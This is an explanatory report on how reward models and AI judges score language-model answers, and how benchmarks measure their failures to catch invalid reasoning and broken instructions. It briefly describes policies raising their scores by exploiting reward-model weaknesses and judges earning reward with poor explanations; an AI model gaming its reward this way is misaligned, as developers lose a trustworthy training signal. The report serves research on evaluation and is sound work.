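# How Reward Models Fail to Check Reasoning and Instructions

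## What reward models are and how their scores train a language model

A reward model is a program, usually a language model itself, that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Developers use these scores late in training, once a language model can follow requests. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The technique suits tasks such as summarising an article, where nobody can write a formula for a good answer. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces it from game playing and robotics in 2017, through summarisation in 2020, to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. Researchers had earlier rewarded models for using the same words as a reference text, and some of those models began to write broken sentences that scored well.

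Suppose a user asks for 16/64 in lowest terms, explained in at most 20 words, and a model answers: "To simplify 16/64, look for what the top and bottom share. Both contain the digit 6, so cancel the sixes, which leaves 1/4. In lowest terms, the fraction is 1/4." The answer reads well and ends on the right number, but it is 30 words long and its middle step is wrong. Crossing out a shared digit is not division, and doing the same to 16/36 would give 1/3 instead of the correct 4/9.

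To detect the length error, a reward model would have to find the limit in the prompt, count the answer's words at least roughly, and compare the two. To detect the error in cancelling the sixes, it would have to check whether each sentence follows from the one before, even though the conclusion is true. Either finding would then have to lower the score by enough to matter. Developers don't program these operations into an ordinary reward model, which learns them, or fails to, from examples of which answers people preferred.

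### From preferences to a score

The examples are pairs of answers to the same prompt. A labeller reads both and marks a preference, often on a scale of five or eight steps. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers usually reduce this mark to a binary label before training, with one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". Meta used the strength of the preference when it trained Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Lambert also stresses that the chosen answer is often incorrect, because it only has to be better than the alternative.

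The bit also doesn't record why the labeller preferred one answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human ratings, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The labeller preferred the second answer, which is correct but also longer, more polite and more cautious. The label given to the reward model doesn't identify which of these qualities led to the preference.

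Developers can also build pairs that directly target the two faults in the fraction answer. They can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, or have a model answer a prompt twice, with and without a constraint such as "start each sentence with the letter g", and mark the compliant answer as chosen. A reward model learns about such faults from general preference pairs only if a labeller noticed them and let them affect the choice.

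To turn pairs into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 1/1.368$, or a 73% predicted chance that a labeller prefers A. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising

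$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

over all the pairs. A pair that the model ranks correctly by 1 point contributes a loss of 0.31, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by 1 point contributes 1.31.

The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a given prompt would not change the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition. A score of 4 therefore means little on its own. No score marks the boundary between right and wrong answers, and a 4 on one prompt may not be comparable to a 4 on another.

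The usual scalar reward model is a language model whose word-predicting output layer is replaced by a small layer that produces one number. Liu, Shi and Sun write the score as a weighted sum, $r(x,y)=\eta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of numbers by which the language model represents prompt $x$ and answer $y$ together, and $\eta$ holds the weights. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the list has 4,096 entries. The score can penalize an answer for breaking a word limit only if the list contains information about the violation and the weights count it against the answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* interprets the score as representing whatever aspects of an answer the labellers used, on the kinds of answers they saw. The data do not fully determine the score for other kinds of answers.

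### Other kinds of judge

This report uses "judge" for any method of grading an answer, including scalar reward models. Judges differ in what they receive and what they return, so they also differ in which of the two faults they could catch.

| Judge | What it receives | What it returns | On the fraction answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Prompt and answer | One number | A number, with no sign of what raised or lowered it |
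| Generative reward model | Prompt and one or more answers, sometimes with criteria | A written assessment, then a score or choice | Could catch both faults, if the assessment tests for them |
| Prompted judge | The same, plus grading instructions for a general language model | The same | The same, and the wording of the instructions matters |
| Process reward model | Prompt and a solution divided into steps | A score for each step | Should mark the cancelling step wrong; its labels do not cover length |
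| Answer key | The final answer and a stored correct one | 1 or 0 | 1, because 1/4 matches |
| Programmatic check | The text of the answer | Pass or fail on one rule | Fail, at 30 words against a limit of 20 |

Generative reward models must still produce a number, and *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models, describes three ways to get one. One takes the probability that the model assigns to the word "YES" when asked whether an answer is good. Another asks the model for a whole number from 1 to 10 and records a 5 if no readable number appears after three attempts. A third has the model rank four answers and gives 4 points to the first and 1 to the last.

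A prompted judge's evaluations depend heavily on its instructions. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, an early and influential chat evaluation. Under this prompt, the judge should prefer the answer that better follows the user's instructions, weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and ignore the length of the responses. Ignoring length is a sensible guard against rewarding padding, but it also discourages the judge from penalizing answers that exceed a user's word limit.

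Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria to assess one at a time. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubrics extend training to tasks without a single correct answer, but they make the reward depend strongly on the quality of the model that applies them. If a rubric omits "at most 20 words", even a judge that applies it carefully may still pass the fraction answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a judge to apply rubrics by comparing its extracted values and credits with those of stronger models. This training doesn't supervise the judge's free-form reasoning, so the judge can earn full reward with a poor explanation.

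Reward models for mathematics come in two main kinds. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is correct. Lambert points out that its training does not account for errors in reasoning, so the fraction answer would be labeled "correct". A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one version that gives only a verdict on each step and another that writes a rationale before each verdict.

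The term "process reward model" covers models whose step scores mean different things. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels that record whether a step is logically correct from labels that estimate how likely the step is to lead to the right final answer. Developers often produce the second kind automatically, by completing the solution many times from that step and counting successes. In the fraction answer, cancelling the sixes is logically invalid, but nearly every continuation from that step would end at the correct answer, 1/4, so its estimated chance of success would be high.

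Answer keys and programmatic checks involve no learned judgment. *StructVRM* (2025) uses a typical rule, giving a reward of 1 if the extracted answer equals the stored one and 0 otherwise. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use small programs to verify constraints such as "Answer without the letter u". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable by program wherever possible, because the check takes little compute and returns the same score every time. But the score reflects only what the program checks. An exact match ignores how the model reached its answer, and it can reject a correct "0.25" because the stored answer is "1/4". *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists small models built partly to fix such mismatches. A judge can also receive the stored answer and decide whether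 a response agrees with it. A reference-free judge has to decide whether the response is right without a stored answer.

### What happens to the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This does not change the language model. Developers also use the scores to filter training data, fine-tuning a model on the answers that scored best.

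In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score changes the model. The model in training, called the policy and written $\pi$, is adjusted to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty for drift. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that without the penalty, the policy may raise its score by exploiting the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

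Many current systems compute the update from a group of answers. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's reward becomes an advantage, its distance from the group average in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one scores 1, its advantage rises to about +1.7. A 1 that the judge gives by mistake has the same effect on the advantages as a 1 that the answer deserved.

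Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an answer key or a program to supply the reward, and much of reward-based training now works this way. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a pipeline that generates checkable tasks with reference solutions and reward signals. It attributes essentially all of the gains to the scale, diversity and checkability of its data and environments. Developers still use learned judges where a program can't do the checking, which includes most open-ended requests and the reasoning behind a correct final answer.

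### Three ways to miss a fault

A false acceptance occurs when a judge passes a wrong or non-compliant answer or gives it a high score. A false rejection occurs when the judge fails or marks down a correct and compliant answer. A scalar reward model has no pass mark, so its errors show up mainly in comparisons, when a faulty answer outscores a sound one. Whether a verdict is an error also depends on what the reward is meant to measure. An answer key that passes the fraction answer is right about the number, but the pass is a false acceptance if the reward was meant to measure reasoning.

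A judge has a blind spot when it is systematically wrong about some kind of error or question. Lambert's rule of thumb for where blind spots come from is that human preference labels are noisy but have little bias, while labels from AI models are consistent but biased. AI labels may therefore repeat the same mistake throughout a dataset.

A false acceptance can arise in at least three ways, which the weighted sum makes easy to separate. The following example uses invented numbers to compare the fraction answer with a sound 18-word answer.

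- **The judge does not detect the fault.** The wrong step changes nothing in the score. If the answers are otherwise equally good, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred.
- **The judge detects the fault but gives it little weight.** The wrong step costs 0.1 points. The sound answer's chance rises to 52%, which is barely a preference.
- **The judge prefers the faulty answer for another quality.** The wrong step costs a full point, enough for a 73% preference between otherwise equal answers. But the fuller explanation earns 2 points, so the faulty answer finishes 1 point ahead and the 73% goes to it.

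The last two overlap, because any penalty is small compared with a large enough bonus. A judge that cannot detect a bad step probably needs more ability or more time to reason, while one that detects the step but gives it too little weight needs different training pairs or criteria.

Some kinds of study separate these cases better than others. Benchmarks test judges on answers with known faults and count the wrong verdicts, which measures how often a judge fails but seldom shows why. Other experiments insert one wrong step or remove one constraint while keeping the answer's other qualities nearly the same. If the score hardly changes, the judge probably missed the fault or gave it little weight. A generative judge's written reasons can show whether it mentioned the fault before passing the answer, although those reasons may not have produced the verdict. Theory can relate a judge's errors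 to the policy's behaviour under stated assumptions, and correlations can test that link across a limited set of models. To establish what a policy learns from a faulty judge, researchers have to train a policy with that judge, and the result may not hold for other policies, judges or tasks.

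## Tests of choosing the correct answer

The simplest test of a judge is whether it gives the highest score to the correct answer when exactly one of several answers is correct. Suppose the question is to reduce 16/36 to lowest terms. One model divides top and bottom by 4 and answers 4/9, while another crosses out the sixes and answers 1/3. The judge is right if it scores 4/9 higher. Researchers repeat this over hundreds of questions and report the share the judge gets right as its accuracy.

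These tests suit scalar reward models, which have no set score above which an answer counts as correct. Their labels also don't depend on readers' taste. If the correct answer is 4/9, it is the right choice even when a reader finds the explanation for 1/3 friendlier.

### What counts as a good score

Guessing earns 50% when there are two answers and 25% when there are four. An accuracy of 60% is therefore poor on pairs and respectable on sets of four. For a rough comparison, suppose a judge recognises the correct answer on a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest. If a guess succeeds with probability $c$, the judge's accuracy is

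$$a = k + (1-k)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

At 60% accuracy, $k$ is 20% on pairs and 47% on sets of four. At 90% it is 80% on pairs and 87% on sets of four, so the format matters less at high accuracy. The formula is approximate, because judges don't guess evenly when they don't know the answer. For example, a judge that favors long answers will do worse than chance on questions where the wrong answers are longer.

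Prompted judges usually receive both answers in one prompt, and their choice can depend on which answer comes first. Researchers often present each pair twice, with the order swapped, and count the pair as correct only if the judge picks the correct answer both times. Under this rule, a judge that chooses at random each time succeeds on 25% of pairs, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so order cannot affect its scores and its chance level stays at 50%.

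### RewardBench and JudgeBench

Nathan Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024, and Malik and colleagues describe it as the first and most widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one, in areas such as chat, safety and reasoning. The reasoning items set correct maths solutions against incorrect ones and working code against buggy code. These items soon became too easy to distinguish between the best judges. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) noted that the strongest model already reached 97% on them. They suspected contamination, since developers widely train reward models on datasets such as PRM800K, a collection of graded maths solutions.

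Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench to be harder. They took exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming problems that came with an answer key or tests, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept only the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, then paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one. This gave 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. Because one model wrote both answers, they look alike, and a judge gains little from recognising the better writer. They also removed answers that an automatic checker had failed only for their formatting, since a judge could have used the odd format to spot the answer marked wrong.

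Five reward models from the top of the RewardBench rankings scored between 59% and 64% on these pairs. They did best on maths, at 64% to 84%. On coding, four of the five scored exactly 50%. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, scored 51% with plain instructions and 57% when told to write its own answer first. Most of the judges fine-tuned for grading did worse, and one, PandaLM, scored 13%.

Tan and colleagues call GPT-4o's plain-prompt result no better than random guessing, which seems too harsh. They required consistent verdicts across both answer orders, so a judge guessing at random would have scored about 25%. By the guessing formula, GPT-4o with the better prompt recognised the correct answer on about 42% of the pairs, and the best reward model, which scored 64%, did so on about 29%. The exact figures depend on how each judge behaves when it is unsure, but the raw percentages probably make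 the reward models look stronger relative to GPT-4o than they were.

Building pairs from one model's mistakes also makes the test harder for that model. Tan and colleagues repeated the procedure with answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a judge, Sonnet was correct on 64% of the pairs built from GPT-4o's answers but only 45% of those built from its own. Developers who have a model grade its own answers will probably get accuracy closer to 45%.

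### One correct answer among four

RewardBench 2, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues that uses small programs to verify constraints, makes guessing less likely to succeed by giving most of its 1,865 items one correct answer and three incorrect ones. The maths part has 183 questions that people had asked a chatbot, from school geometry and physics to university calculus and chemistry. Earlier benchmarks had mostly reused questions from published tests. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with twenty common evaluations and made sure none overlapped.

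Eight models that were strong at maths each answered every question five times. The most common result became a provisional answer key, and a small language model marked which answers matched it. The team then chose one matching answer and three that didn't match. Each of these steps can go wrong on ordinary people's questions, where correct answers can differ in rounding, units or detail, so the team checked all 183 items by hand.

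One question is what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct answer is acute and scalene. All three wrong answers describe the triangle as obtuse, and two of them include the claim that 80° is greater than 90°. A judge could reject those two by working out the right answer or by noticing the false claim.

| Judge | Kind | Maths | Average of all six parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 89.8% | 79.5% |
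| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted | 85.2% | 77.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 75.0% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted | 74.9% | 76.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 70.5% | 75.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 62.8% | 73.1% |

The best scalar model on maths, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the correct answer on 142 of the 183 questions (78%). It leads the benchmark overall because it scores above 96% on safety and on staying on topic. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is almost 5 points behind it on average but 12 points ahead on maths, so a developer who chose by the average would get the weaker judge of maths. With only 183 questions, a score near 78% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Gemini's lead is probably real, but the order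 of the four judges between 74% and 78% could be due to chance. Malik and colleagues also tried two prompts with each general model, one that ranked the four answers together and one that rated each answer out of ten, and reported whichever worked better, which gives the prompted judges a small advantage.

Scalar reward models did improve. The two Skywork models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 are 15 points apart on maths. The starting model also makes a large difference. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same two preference datasets from different starting models. The one that started from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6% on maths, compared with 61.7% for one that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 69.9% for one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The Qwen models are strong at maths, which suggests that some of a reward model's ability to recognise correct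 answers comes from its starting model.

### Judges that reason before the verdict

The two Gemini judges are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. JudgeBench gives cleaner evidence that this helps. Tan and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini with the same prompt at three levels of reasoning effort, and its accuracy was 71% at low, 77% at medium and 81% at high. Accuracy rose most on the reasoning puzzles, from 69% to 90%, and only from 84% to 88% on maths. Since only the reasoning effort changed, at least some of the model's errors at lower settings came from too little checking and not from a settled preference for the wrong answer.

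Developers can also train this behaviour into a reward model. Chen, Li and colleagues did so in *RM-R1* (2025), which treats grading as a reasoning task. They used ordinary preference pairs, but the model has to write an assessment before it names the better answer. The model first learns to imitate assessments that stronger models wrote. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which its reward depends on whether its final choice matches the label.

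RM-R1 first classifies a prompt as mainly a chat request or a reasoning problem. For a chat request, it writes a rubric for that request and applies it to both answers. For a reasoning problem, it solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its solution. Asked to simplify 16/36, for example, it would work out 4/9 and choose the answer that matches.

The gains on reasoning items were large. On the maths pairs of RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the answers, the best RM-R1 model reached about 92%, against 73% for the best earlier model. On code it reached 74%, against 63%. Its average lead over much larger models was at most 4.9 points across three benchmarks that also cover chat and safety. Writing out a solution seems to help most on problems that can be worked out, such as maths and code.

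In the second stage, as in the rubric training described earlier, a poor written assessment can still earn full reward. Such training therefore teaches a judge to reason in whatever way leads to correct choices. For maths, the judge may learn to solve the problem itself and hardly read the candidates' steps.

### Scores in late 2026

The strongest general models now get most JudgeBench pairs right. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 21 of them as prompted judges, mainly to study why judges disagree, and reported their accuracy on 154 JudgeBench pairs. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 scored 93.5% (10 errors), Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B 90.9% and Google's Gemma-4-31B 88.3%.

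Other recent models scored much lower, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 71.4% and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick at 66.9%. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, scored 81.2%, higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to judge reasonably well in general, since it scored 89.4% on pairs drawn from all parts of RewardBench 2, not far below Kimi-K3's 94.4%. It does worse on pairs where both answers come from one model and the error is hard to see.

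These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024. For the overall verdict, Cao and colleagues showed the judge each pair in only one order, so guessing would earn 50% and a judge swayed by the order would lose fewer points. They also drew their sample from 617 pairs rather than the original 350, so it probably includes the set written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scoring change can't explain all of the rise from GPT-4o's 57% to more than 90%. By the guessing formula, 57% with both orders corresponds to recognising 42% of the correct answers, and 93.5% with one order corresponds to 87%.

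Cao and colleagues tested only prompted general models, so the comparison doesn't cover scalar reward models. On RewardBench 2, scalar reward models improved clearly up to 2025 but still scored 12 points below the best prompted judge on maths.

### Whether the judge could have answered the question

Tan and colleagues based JudgeBench on the hypothesis that a model that can't reliably answer a question will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. To test this, they compared four models' accuracy at solving the JudgeBench questions with the same models' accuracy as judges. GPT-4o scored 55% at solving and 57% at judging, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 65% and 64%, Llama 3.1 405B 58% and 57%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 40% and 47%.

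Judging and solving scores match less closely within subjects. On maths, GPT-4o judged 75% of pairs correctly but solved only 59% of the problems, perhaps because mistakes in written working are easier to spot than to avoid. On coding, Sonnet solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. Predicting whether a program passes every test may be harder than writing one that does.

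Averages like these can't show whether the questions a judge misjudges are the ones it can't answer itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) checked this question by question. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the 1,200 answers, failing any answer that contained an error, as instructed. Five of the six models then served as judges, so the researchers knew whether each judge had answered each question correctly.

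The researchers tested each judge with no reference answer, with its own answer as a reference, and with an expert's answer. They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On balanced pairs without ties, a κ of 0.86 corresponds to agreement on 93% of pairs, and a κ of 0.16 to 58%.

Without a reference, judges agreed well with the experts only on questions that the judges could answer themselves. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement (κ) was 0.56 where the judge had also been right and 0.22 where it had been wrong. Giving the judge an expert's answer raised these values to 0.74 and 0.57. The type of reference mattered most on questions that the judge had answered incorrectly. When GPT-4o judged pairs, κ on those questions fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when its own answer was the reference.

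On hard questions, the judges failed mainly because they lacked the right answer. Giving them a correct reference helped a lot, whereas it would have helped little if the answers had simply been hard to read and compare. With an expert's answer, the small Qwen 2.5 7B could even judge better than GPT-4o without one.

A wrong reference was worse than none. The researchers edited expert answers to reach a false conclusion while keeping their style. With these as references, κ was 0.21, compared with 0.46 without a reference. The judges evidently relied more on the reference than on their own assessment of the answers. Judges like RM-R1, which begin by writing their own solution, face a similar risk. If that solution is wrong, the judge may mark down a correct answer for disagreeing with it. RM-R1 can revise its solution when it evaluates the candidates, which may reduce this risk.

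Krumdick and colleagues also tested five reward models that led the RewardBench rankings. Some did no better than old formulas that count the words an answer shares with the expert's answer. The comparison favored the formulas, because they used the expert's answer and the reward models didn't have it. Still, the results show that a high RewardBench rank guaranteed little about a model's performance on specialist questions.

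The judges in this experiment are from 2024. Newer models can answer far more questions, which makes them better judges but also changes what JudgeBench measures. JudgeBench consists of questions that GPT-4o sometimes got wrong. A 2026 model that can solve nearly all of them can reach 90% accuracy by solving each question and picking the answer that matches its own. It could be much less accurate on questions that are as hard for it as these were for GPT-4o, and those are the questions that matter when a judge grades a policy as capable as itself.

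*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves a related limit on using judges to evaluate new models. Researchers can correct for a judge's bias by comparing some of its verdicts with reliable labels. But if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can reduce the number of reliable labels needed by more than half.

### Correct choices without checked steps

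In the maths parts of JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, an answer counts as correct if its final result is right. An answer that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes could therefore be labelled correct and paired with an answer that ends on 1/8. A judge that solves the problem and checks only the last line picks the correct answer, and so does a judge that reads every step, rejects the cancelling and still ranks 1/4 above 1/8. Both judges get the same result on this test, but only the second would lower the score of a policy that had learned to cancel digits.

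Correct results with invalid reasoning occur in practice. When Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions, 15 were wrong or reached a correct result by invalid reasoning. Grading instructions often don't require judges to check for invalid steps. In *VerifyBench* (2025), another benchmark for judges, the prompt for judging without a reference instructs the judge to analyse the problem and decide whether the given solution "is a correct answer". A judge could follow that prompt and still accept the solution that cancels the sixes.

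Choosing between answers is also easier than grading one alone. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges agreed more with experts when they picked between a correct and an incorrect answer than when they marked a single answer. They attribute this partly to large differences in quality between the paired answers. In training, all the answers may be wrong, a case that benchmarks with a correct answer in every item don't test. If a policy writes four wrong answers to a hard question and a scalar reward model gives them different scores, training still makes the highest-scoring one more likely.

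## Tests of finding the faulty step in a solution

Researchers can test whether a judge checks the steps by giving it a single solution and asking it to identify the first wrong step, or to say that every step is correct. For example, a solution might reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. The final answer is correct, so checking the last line is not enough, and the judge has to identify the cancellation as the error.

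### ProcessBench and its score

The usual benchmark for this task is ProcessBench, which Chujie Zheng and colleagues released in 2024. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of solutions by several language models to problems from four collections of increasing difficulty: GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and the last two collections reach olympiad level. Each solution has a label that gives the position of its first error or marks it as error-free.

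The score combines two accuracies. Let $a$ be the share of faulty solutions in which the judge names exactly the right step, and $b$ the share of sound solutions that it declares sound. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$F = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Suppose a test has 50 faulty and 50 sound solutions, and a judge labels all 100 sound. It gets every sound solution right, so $b$ is 100%, but it finds no errors, so $a$ is 0. Its score is 0, while its plain accuracy is 50%. A judge that gets every sound solution right and finds 5 of the 50 errors has a score of 18% and a plain accuracy of 55%.

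Some early reward models behaved much like this. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists both accuracies for a range of judges. On GSM8K, RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B passed 99% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 34% of the faulty ones, for a score of 50%. The table gives the paper's results for four other judges, with both accuracies on Omni-MATH, the hardest collection.

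| Judge | Kind | Errors located, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions passed, Omni-MATH | Average score, all four collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 14.2% | 73.0% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted | 36.6% | 90.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 45.2% | 65.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 55.2% | 83.0% | 73.5% |

Judges that reason before giving a verdict do better. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured average scores on ProcessBench of 82.0% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and 83.3% for their own 4-billion-parameter judge. The prompt they print for their judge includes the correct final answer. If they also used this prompt on ProcessBench, their judge could immediately identify any solution with a wrong final answer as faulty, while a judge without the correct answer would have to work that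 out itself.

The ProcessBench results from 2026 are lower, because the researchers were mostly trying to make process reward models cheaper to train. Xie and colleagues reached 57.4% and Gadetsky and colleagues about 48%, both below the 73.5% of the older Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Neither study tested the leading general models of late 2026, which would probably score well above all three.

### What the labels teach

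Models like Math-Shepherd score poorly partly because of their automatic training labels. These labels depend on whether completions from a step reach the right answer, so a wrong step like cancelling the sixes can be labelled correct. In the version that Xie and colleagues used, one success in eight completions is enough for a step to pass. They also point out that a capable model may correct the mistake in its completion, which lets the wrong step pass.

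To remove such cases, they used a language model to discard completions that succeeded only by revising the step in question. Training on the corrected labels raised their reward model's average on ProcessBench from 30% to 44%. They then retrained it several times, each time replacing labels that strongly conflicted with the model's predictions, and the average reached 57%. Over the whole process, the share of errors it located on Omni-MATH rose from 13% to 33%.

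Repairs also complicate the task itself. In PRM800K, the collection of graded maths solutions, annotation stops at the first error. A model trained on it never learns whether later steps put the error right. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore estimate two probabilities for each step $t$: $\alpha_t$, that it breaks a valid derivation, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs a broken one. The probability $p_t$ that the derivation is valid after step $t$ is then

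$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

If a step breaks a valid derivation with probability 0.9, the probability $p$ that the derivation is valid falls from 1 to 0.1. If the next step repairs the break with probability 0.8 and no risk of a new one, $p$ recovers to 0.82. When used to guide a search through partial solutions, this model beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by an average of 5.6%. A test that covers only finding the first wrong step can't measure how well a model recognises repairs.

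Reward models that are better at finding errors aren't always better at choosing between answers. Gadetsky and colleagues trained their reward model without any correctness labels. They wrote "+" or "−" after each step, measured the probability a language model assigned to those marks, and trained the reward model to predict the most plausible position of the first error. It located errors far less well than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, but when each model picked the best of eight answers to maths problems, they were right 60.1% and 60.6% of the time. Ten process reward models scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, while perfect selection would have scored 69.1%. That comparison counts only final answers, so a model gets full credit for picking a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

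### High scores for wrong steps

Process reward models err mostly by giving high scores to steps that look plausible but are wrong. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) call this "overcredit bias" in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. Their evidence comes from PRMBench, a benchmark with a label on every step.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% |
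| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% |

The last column is the false-acceptance rate. The two scalar models at the top accept more than two thirds of the wrong steps. ThinkPRM and GenPRM, which write an assessment first, accept fewer, but GenPRM also rejects nearly half of the correct steps. The bias is therefore common but not universal. Some of the differences between judges reflect how strict they are rather than how well they tell right from wrong.

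Agrawal and colleagues attribute the bias to an imbalance in the training labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because one wrong step makes a solution incorrect and most of the steps before it are correct. The usual training objective treats each step as a separate yes-or-no question. A model that learned nothing about mathematics would do best under that objective by giving every step a 73% chance of being correct, and at the usual cut-off of 50% it would accept every step.

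Their own experiments suggest that imbalance in the training data is only part of the cause. When they retrained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on equal numbers of correct and wrong steps with the usual objective, its false-acceptance rate fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%. Training on the same data with a comparison objective lowered it to 61.8%. Some of the bias may have been too well established for a short retraining to undo. But GPT-4o, a general model, also accepted 42% of the wrong steps, so plausible errors are probably just hard to detect.

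The proposed correction, PRISM, uses such comparisons to train the reward model to score a correct next step above a wrong one that follows the same beginning. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss that developers use for whole answers. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues took a later step from the same solution and labelled it a wrong next step. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, the final root is a wrong next step if the simplifications that lead to it are still missing. This gave about 220,000 pairs. They dropped the pairs that the model ranked the wrong way round and trained on the rest from easy to hard. The method directly penalises unexplained jumps, but it might also teach the model to penalise legitimate shortcuts.

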